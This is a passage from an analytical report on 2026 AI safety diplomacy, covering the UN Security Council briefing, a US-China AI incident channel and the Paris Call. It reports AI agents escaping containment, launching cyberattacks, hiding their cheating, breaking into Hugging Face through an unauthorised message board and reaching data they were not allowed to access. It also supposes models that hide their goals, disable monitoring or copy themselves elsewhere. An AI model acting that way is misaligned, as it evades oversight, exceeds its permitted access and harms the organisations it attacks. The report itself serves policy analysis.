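On the day of the launch, a Norwegian radio interviewer asked Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister, what a call like this changes. Micaelsen more or less conceded that its effect would be limited, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had. A few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research, he said, while its consequences were global.

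The signatories' strongest tool is access to their markets. The EU's AI Act already requires developers who offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents, wherever the developers are based. Von der Leyen's signature matters more than most because the Commission enforces those rules. Norway or Kenya alone would have far less influence over an American company.

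Using that tool could have serious drawbacks. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies. If they adopt foreign frontier AI, they depend on the states that control it, which could restrict the service or withhold the best models. If they limit adoption, they may fall irreversibly behind. The first danger was shown to be real in June, when a United States order led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. The memo suggests that such countries pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. That would give them more bargaining power, but it would also add another developer to the race.

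Persuasion takes less effort, and some companies were already receptive. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November, although the US government did not. This shows that American companies will endorse safety promises without their government, but it doesn't show that Støre and Stubb's text influenced them. Several company heads had asked for restraint before that text existed.

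In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, so even a sincere executive has a reason to wait for a rule that applies to everyone. The Call's signatories can't provide such a rule without the United States and China, which both took part in the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI two days after the Call.

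## The Security Council briefing and the US-China incident channel, September 2026

The United States and China did not sign the Call for Control, but within days of its launch both took part in two other discussions of frontier AI. On 23 September, a scientist and three company heads described to the UN Security Council the risk of people losing control of AI. Speakers at the Council were very open about grave risks, but its members do not appear to have agreed on anything. President Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington that day for a three-day summit, where he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments published little about the danger that prompted the agreement.

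### How France got the subject onto the agenda

The Security Council has 15 members, and five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution. The presidency passes to a different member every month. The president can propose a meeting, choose its theme and suggest outside speakers, called briefers. No member can veto such procedural steps, and a briefing doesn't have to end in a decision.

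France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026. On 14 September, a French diplomatic source said a meeting on AI was likely the following week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU* (2026). Because the Council deals with international peace and security, France had to explain why AI belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

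The French meeting on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Britain had held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members also held an informal dialogue on the subject on 2 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026).

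### What the briefers said

Yoshua Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video link.

Bengio told the Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said, according to his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He also attacked the companies whose heads were about to speak. They had said they would slow down if they could but that competition trapped them in a race, and he argued that they were able to slow down.

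The company heads were almost as direct. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI". Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported both remarks for the Associated Press (AP) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

Delangue disagreed about the tone, although OpenAI's agents had attacked his own company. He said science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he saw the biggest risk as "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

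On the four questions for judging candour, the briefing did better than any joint text by governments on the first three. Speakers named loss of control, used words at the top of the scale for severity and treated at least part of the danger as present. But they couldn't commit any government to anything, so what they offered instead was a list of proposals:

- **Bengio:** licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy.
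- **Altman:** common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities.
- **Amodei:** narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and a notification system for serious incidents.
- **Delangue:** mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did, and more use of open-source AI.

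All four wanted better information about incidents. This is probably the easiest request for governments to grant, because it doesn't require them to slow anyone down.

The briefers' freedom also has a drawback, because each speaks from a particular position. Three of them run companies that new rules would affect. Delangue called for more open-source AI, which would suit his company because it hosts such AI. Bengio has no such product to sell, but his proposals went beyond his role as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, which only summarises evidence. He did tell the Council that the future "remains uncertain and debated", but a listener who remembered only "real and imminent" would have a less accurate picture of expert opinion than a reader of the report.

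### A meeting without a text

The Council does not appear to have adopted any text on 23 September. Reports by AP and Xinhua mention no resolution or statement, and neither does the Center on International Cooperation's account of the week.

France probably could not have obtained a strong text from the Council. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. The Council's other usual form is a presidential statement. Unlike a chair's statement, it needs all 15 members to agree to the wording before the president reads it out on the Council's behalf.

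The Council's difficulties with another subject that month suggest how the negotiations might have gone. On 11 September, also under the French presidency, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports tense talks over naming specific groups and over new language on technology. The members had this trouble even though they all say they oppose terrorism, and they have no similar agreement that anyone should restrain frontier AI.

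France could still have published a summary in its own name, as Britain did in 2023. A summary would have recorded which ideas several members supported. Without one, outsiders have only the speeches, from which each news organisation picks its own quotations.

### The positions of the five permanent members

The permanent members disagreed less over whether AI is dangerous than over who should act. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, summarised all five positions, and AP quoted three of them at greater length.

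| Country and speaker | On the danger | On who should act |
|---|---|---|
| France: Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Compared AI to the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the dawn of the atomic age | Countries should write rules together within the UN and create a global governance mechanism |
| United Kingdom: Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | Said the company heads' warnings "are right" | Governments should ensure safety and transparency; Britain will seek one set of global standards through the G20 |
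| United States: Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Said worries about control are no reason to pause | No new global governance structure |
| China: Fu Cong, ambassador | Called for equal weight on development and security | Countries should cooperate more closely; governance should be shared |
| Russia: Alexander Lepkin, deputy ambassador | Put human control over AI first in reducing risk | Each state should decide on its own controls; talks should be between governments and by consensus |

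Kratsios warned against discussions in the Council and elsewhere drifting "toward global governance". Trump had taken the same position a day earlier. But Kratsios offered allies and partners a share in AI's benefits.

China's language understated its disagreement with Washington. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's call for shared global governance with the American rejection of international controls. China had already taken this position in December 2024, when Fu told the Council that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that a few countries should not decide how to govern it, according to Zhang's *China’s envoy* (2024). The complaint was partly about "discriminatory barriers", so by "shared governance" China also means access to technology.

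Lepkin, speaking for Russia, put human control first, much as the signatories of the Call did. But if every state sets its own controls, no outside body can check a Russian or an American model. Talks by consensus would let Moscow block a text, and talks "between governments" would give company heads and scientists a smaller part than they had that day. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* records that Russia had also warned the Council in 2024 against imposing rules led by the West.

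A joint text could perhaps have included a sentence on human control. Agreeing on what should follow would have been much harder, since Barrot wanted a global mechanism and Kratsios ruled one out. Weakening "catastrophic" to "serious" would not have settled that dispute, just as mild wording had not won over the United States in Paris.

### The UN's own experts

In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. As this year's session opened, the panel published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents, using the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face's timeline shows about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

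Misalignment, which 22 leaders left out of their Call, was the subject of a UN panel's document that came out at almost the same time. The panel addressed it even though nearly every state belongs to the UN. As with the scientific report that came out of Bletchley, the deciding factor seems to be whether governments have to approve each sentence. An account of a documented break-in is also hard to dismiss as speculation, which is how Kratsios described safety concerns in New Delhi.

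The Secretary-General has some of the same freedom. On 23 November, António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Unlike the leaders' Call, his sets a deadline, but he can't make governments meet it. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, which would avoid the veto, but the framework might then lack American support.

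Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told AP that the UN was "not in the driver’s seat" of the global discussion on AI but had not been kicked out of the car. That description fits the Council meeting fairly well. Company heads put their warnings on the record in front of the US and China, but neither country had to respond with anything more than a speech.

### What Washington and Beijing announced

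Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, technology was an important part of the US-China relationship, but neither government's public summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* after the meeting saw uncertain promise in the newly announced channels for dialogue between the two countries.

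AI was much more prominent in the lead-up to the September summit. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators doubted American motives, saying Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

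On 26 September, the US and China announced plans to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They would also use it to discuss risks and benefits, and they scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November, according to the AP report in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's readout was one page long and gave few details. AP's account of the two statements includes no definition of an incident, no deadline for reporting one and no description of what either government fears might happen.

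The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). AP's report on the readouts does not mention this agreement, so it is unclear whether the Chinese government described it the same way.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that would far surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking, and many who warn of human extinction have such a system in mind. Trump used the word as praise on the same day he rejected efforts to control the technology. The White House uses it without referring to any risk or how severe that risk might be, so the word doesn't make the text more candid. It could even make plain warnings harder to write, because if every chatbot is "super intelligence", negotiators have no separate word for the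 systems that worry researchers most.

### How an incident channel could help

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers, and they may conclude that the US government ordered it and prepare to retaliate. With a working channel, American officials could tell them that the agents had escaped, what the company was doing to stop the agents, and which systems to disconnect. China could do the same if a Chinese model attacked an American target.

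The incident channel can work even if the two governments disagree about loss of control. An official who considers human extinction a fantasy still wants to know whether an intrusion was deliberate. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, although they agreed on little else.

Amodei had asked the Council three days earlier for a notification system for AI incidents significant to global security. The US-China channel is a two-country version of that idea, but it didn't result from the briefing, since Bessent had described the talks beforehand. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the summit's emphasis on crisis management and working-level contacts was meant to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a good argument for preferring a channel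 to a declaration, because officials can use a channel during an emergency, when a well-worded warning from the previous year would be of little help.

But a channel works only if each side answers and believes what the other says. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon reported that China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. An AI channel also needs a definition of an incident. If the definition covers only attacks that cause serious damage, governments might not report the near misses from which they could learn most. The value of the September agreement therefore depends heavily on what officials settled at the November dialogue, which neither readout could show.

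### What a group of two leaves out

Two governments are the smallest possible group, and these two oversee most frontier development. In the simple model of random limits, two governments picked at random could accept wording with a strength of about 0.33 on average, well above the figure for seven. Yet the Washington announcements were no plainer about the danger than the G7's mention of "potential risks" in June. The model estimates the strongest text a group could accept, not whether the group wants to publish it. Two rivals negotiating over tariffs, rare earths and military contacts had little reason to do so.

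Their officials may have been far more candid in private. If so, the channel could help the two governments, but the public and other countries would learn nothing from it. Thin wording also makes it hard to hold either leader to the agreement, because outsiders can't tell what would count as a failure to report.

The incidents of 2026 show that countries outside the channel might also need to know about incidents. Australia would not have learned through a channel between Washington and Beijing that an American company's agent had accessed its health statistics. It also has no say in which incidents the two governments tell each other about. Fu's 2024 objection to decisions by a few countries applies to this arrangement too, although China is now one of those countries.

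An incident channel would also probably miss some dangers. If a company trains a model that conceals its goals, there may be nothing to report until the model acts. Preventing that would take testing before release, or even before training is complete, and agreement on when to stop. The Council's briefers and the signatories of the Call asked for such measures. A channel is more useful than a candid declaration once something has gone wrong, but it can't replace a common standard for what companies may build.

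Governments also have to find out about an incident before they can tell one another. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did because it was the victim and had its own records. When a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, that company may be the only one to know. Washington and Beijing can share through the channel only what American and Chinese companies report to their own governments. Neither readout, as AP described them, required companies to report anything.

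## The Paris Call, November 2026: governments and companies sign together

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel, President Macron hosted a meeting where governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Paris Call named both misalignment and loss of control, which no earlier joint government text of the summit series had done. Most of the signatories' promises on these risks were hedged, and none had a date. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

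### The meeting at the Élysée

About 50 people took part in the event, some in Paris and others by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names the leaders of eight countries besides France, representatives of the UN and the OECD, the heads of seven AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio. Three days beforehand, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had described a much narrower gathering of European AI specialists under the label Global Tech Thinkers.

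Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also took part, but the United States did not sign and does not appear to have explained why. The text leaves safety standards to national authorities and proposes no global regulator, so it avoids much of what Michael Kratsios had objected to at the Security Council. The administration may still have disliked a text that calls for a regulatory framework and cites the Call for Control with approval.

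Macron wrote on X that AI posed "real risks to our collective security", according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). His French post, reproduced by Stanciuc, said he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. That can't have included a written commitment from Bessent. Macron's summary also makes the promises sound firmer than they are, much as the British chair's summary did at Bletchley.

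The Élysée presented the meeting as a continuation of the lunch with company heads at Evian, where Macron had announced a platform for common standards and shared security information. The Paris Call says only that its signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". If this is the same project, it became much less definite in the five months between the two meetings.

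### Six governments or nine

Two signatory governments published different lists within a day of each other.

| | Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Government of the Netherlands, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI | The same companies without Sakana AI |
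| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Most press reports gave the shorter list of governments, but not all of them are independent evidence for it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* took its names from the Canadian prime minister's office. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) links to the same Canadian page. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch page appeared.

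According to the Canadian page, the statement was open to new endorsements and officials were updating it, so both lists could have been correct when they came out. But the nine governments on the longer list are exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended the meeting, so a Dutch official might have copied the attendance list by mistake.

The company names make that less likely. Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia are on the Dutch list, although the Élysée did not name them among the companies at the meeting. Sakana AI attended but is not on it. The compiler evidently used a source other than the attendance list for the companies, and the Netherlands, as a signatory, was well placed to know who else had signed. The best current count is nine governments and nine or ten companies, depending on whether Sakana AI withdrew or was left off by accident.

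Even the wording differs slightly between versions. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference matters because verification means checking whether others keep their promises. Canada posted its copy 55 minutes before the Élysée posted the English text, so it may have used an earlier draft.

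### "Model misalignment, including loss of control"

The first of the text's three commitments contains its main passage on risk. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus particularly on misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

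The Paris wording uses ordinary technical terms such as "loss of control", which are plainer than Bletchley's "issues of control". This could help future negotiators, because a delegation that finds "loss of control" too close to science fiction will have to explain why several heads of government have signed a text that uses it.

The Paris Call lists loss of control as a risk, but its signatories, unlike the ministers at Seoul, did not explain what they meant by it. The Paris Call does not state what loss of control would look like, how likely it is or how bad it could be.

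The Call's language on severity is mild. Its strongest phrases are "serious harm", "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks", and the word "catastrophic" does not appear. "Large-scale damages" comes closest to describing a catastrophe, but it appears in a passage about legal responsibility and could equally refer to a very expensive software failure.

The text is harder to classify on whether the danger is present. Unlike the leaders in the Call for Control, the signatories did not report that AI systems had escaped safeguards. But they wrote of sharing information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which treats failures of control, like cyberattacks, as events for which companies and governments should have a reporting routine. It would be odd to set up such a routine for something purely hypothetical.

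### What each side promised

The verbs differ a good deal from one promise to the next.

| Who | Subject | Wording and limits |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Common framework for evaluation | "Committed to establishing" it; no date |
| All signatories | Publishing evaluation results | "Agree to publish", but only "non-sensitive findings" |
| All signatories | Compliance with safety standards | "Commit to ensure strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
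| All signatories | Sharing information about incidents | "Committed to" it in general; only "recognize the value" of strengthening arrangements for timely alerts |
| Developers | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | "Commit to disclose" |
| Developers | Outside testing | "Commit" to support it, with several qualifiers |
| Developers | Shutdown mechanisms | "Commit to implement" them for operations "within their control" |
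| Governments | Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | "Recognize the need" to clarify it |
| Governments | Channels for whistleblowers | "Commit to offer" them |

**Outside testing.** The word "appropriate" occurs only twice in the text, both times in the developers' promise on outside testing. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators no early access to its models could argue that this is its existing practice.

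Yet a few lines earlier, all the signatories had committed to strict compliance with national safety standards, "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and that sentence doesn't include the word "appropriate". A campaigner can therefore quote the text to show that companies accepted independent testing, while a company lawyer can argue from it that they accepted testing only when they think it suitable. The lawyer probably has the better case, because the sentence containing "appropriate" deals specifically with what developers must do.

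The promise of strict compliance also requires nothing of a company if no national authority has set a standard to comply with. If an authority has set demanding rules, the company is promising to obey the law.

**Shutdown mechanisms.** The companies' most concrete promise is to build mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use. That matters because a model can cause trouble long before its release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer was using them. A developer with a working mechanism could stop such agents on its own computers as soon as it noticed what they were doing.

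A developer would have to notice a problem before using the mechanism, but developers only "recognize" the importance of real-time monitoring. The signatories also did not specify when a developer has to use the mechanism, so a company could install one and never use it. The words "within their control" exclude the hardest cases. A developer can't switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a model that has copied itself to somebody else's servers.

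**Alerts.** The passage on incidents would fill two gaps in the US-China channel if acted on. It covers reports from companies to governments, without which governments have little to tell one another. It also covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses. If a model tries and fails to disable its monitoring during a test, nobody is harmed, but other developers training similar models would want to know. All the signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. On specifics, such as how to classify incidents and when to report near misses, they only recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements.

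Developers acknowledged the risk that people will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", or altering the model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. They want to address this while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The sentence states the problem fairly but imposes no duty, which is convenient for signatories that publish or host open-weight models, such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

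Governments recognised a need for laws that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The sentence starts with the interests of the people affected and ends with "legal certainty" for AI companies' "economic development". The two aims can be compatible, since clear rules help both victims and businesses. But a cap on what companies must pay would also provide legal certainty, and it could leave victims with less compensation.

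Governments made their firmest promise on whistleblowing. They will offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This might help an engineer in Paris or London. An engineer in San Francisco could perhaps use a French channel too, but American law would mostly determine whether an American employer could then fire that engineer.

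The text contains no deadline, even for the common framework on which much of the rest depends. The signatories also did not agree on a shared limit for risk, such as a ban on releasing models that can copy themselves to outside computers. Until governments agree on such thresholds, as ministers at Seoul had hoped to do, each company will continue to set its own.

### The charge that it "lacks teeth"

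CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. In 2025, CeSIA helped organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on things AI must never do. The Paris Call contains no such limits, so it was unlikely to satisfy the group. Scott wrote that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

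The signatories do not appear to have replied to CeSIA in public. The nearest thing to a defence is Macron's claim that the participants shared an understanding of the situation and had to act together.

The criticism is right about enforcement and limits, but it is less convincing as a criticism of a voluntary declaration, which can't fine the companies that sign it. Only a law can do that, and the companies signed a statement that there is a consensus on the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". A government that proposes such a law can remind them that they signed. They could answer that the proposed law is not clear or predictable enough, and the text doesn't specify how strict the framework should be.

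A missing date is harder to excuse, because governments did not need a law to promise a draft evaluation framework by mid-2027 or to name the office that would receive incident reports.

### What the companies' signatures add

Of the ten companies on the Canadian list, four are American (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) and one is from each of the other G7 countries. The American, German and Italian governments are on neither list, so six of the ten companies are based in countries whose governments have not signed.

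The main advantage of letting companies sign is that they can commit to things foreign governments can't order them to do. Norway and Finland can't order an American company to build a shutdown mechanism, and in their Call for Control they could only ask companies to act. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to build one. The promise should apply to models in their American data centres, whatever the US government thinks of the text.

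Fewer than ten of those signatures matter much for frontier AI. Synthesia is known for artificial video presenters and Black Forest Labs for image generators. Neither is likely to build the general-purpose models that might escape human control, so most of the promises by "developers of frontier models" would require little of them.

A public promise might also have some legal force, even in a nonbinding text, because regulators in many countries can act against companies that mislead the public. If a developer announced that it had shutdown mechanisms and a regulator found that it had none, the regulator could act against the company. But it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

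### What they may cost

Companies that sign a text can expect a say in its wording. The signatories have not published any drafts, so outsiders can't tell which phrases the companies asked for. The clause on outside testing uses "appropriate" twice, and it looks as if somebody bargained over that clause in particular. The reference to existing practices suits developers most.

Governments can write this way without companies' help. The Bletchley Declaration has several such phrases, and no company signed it. In Paris, governments applied the phrase "recognize the need" to a legal duty of their own. Some might also have worried that compulsory testing would drive investment away.

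The companies evidently did not prevent the text from naming the risk. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both used stronger language at the Security Council in September, so the phrase "loss of control" is unlikely to have troubled them. A company can gain from such a warning because it draws attention to how powerful its products are. A request from an outside evaluator to see an unreleased model is more inconvenient for a company than the warning is.

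The Paris Call describes the danger plainly, but several of its duties are weakly worded. As at Bletchley, the weak duties may have made the plain description easier to accept.

Equal billing for companies and governments also raises a question of legitimacy, because the companies helped to state what future rules governing them should look like. According to the Canadian list, four research and civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. They provide some independent scrutiny, but the Dutch page does not mention them.

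### The missing governments and companies

The Élysée did not name Google or Meta among the companies at the November meeting, and neither appears to have explained its absence. Both had signed the Seoul commitments and attended the lunch at Evian, so they do not object in general to voluntary promises or to meeting Macron. France may not have invited them, or they may have declined the text. An alert system without Google would miss incidents at one of the few companies that build the most capable models.

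Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company is on either list. This is a step back from Seoul, where Zhipu.ai signed the companies' commitments. For a Chinese developer, signing in Paris would have meant joining a text that three of its largest American rivals had endorsed but its own government had not.

The Paris Call also has much less support among governments than the Call for Control. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. The other 15 countries that signed the earlier text, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, are not on the Paris lists, and neither is the European Commission. The Commission's absence is a practical weakness, because it could have tied the promise of strict compliance to the EU rules it already enforces.

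Sierra Leone is an unexpected addition. It is one of the world's poorest countries, none of which signed the Call for Control. One signature from a poor country doesn't make the signatories representative, but it brings in a government with no AI industry to protect.

In the same week, dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, signed a separate French AI declaration on protecting children, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The Emirates had also signed the Call for Control, but they are not on the lists for the Paris Call. The children's declaration may have attracted more countries than the Paris Call because its subject is less divisive, as the G7 had found in June, or simply because France asked more countries to sign it.

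### Britain signs, with the G20 ahead

Britain, which had declined the Paris statement of February 2025, signed this one, probably on the evening of the meeting or overnight, although the British government does not appear to have announced it. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published early on the evening of 9 November, reported that Andy Burnham had taken part in the discussion but did not mention a signature. The Canadian page, last edited after midnight London time, did not list Britain. The Dutch page did by late morning on 10 November, and it dated every signature 9 November.

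It has not given a reason for signing either. Burnham told the other participants that governments had to remain clear-eyed about AI's risks and international cooperation was important, and he offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. These are reasons to take part in a meeting, but a government could accept them all without signing anything.

In 2025, British ministers said they wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. The Paris Call addresses both objections. It sets out separate tasks for governments and developers, covers cyberattacks, weapons and failures of control, and gives a role to the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates. Britain's change of position is consistent with its stated objections, though it also had a different prime minister by then.

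If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed the Paris Call and the United States did not, which is also some evidence against the suspicion that London follows Washington. The two countries had made the same choice on the main joint texts since Bletchley, including two that neither signed. Britain was evidently willing to sign a text on frontier risks without American support, at least when a treasury secretary had joined the discussion and the text required little of its signatories.

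Burnham also told the meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and that Britain would seek to advance work on international AI standards. The host normally writes the first draft, so Britain could take the words "loss of control" from the Paris Call. But only four of the G20's 19 member countries (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are on the Dutch list, and under the G20's consensus rule any member, including the United States, China and Russia, could put the phrase back in square brackets.
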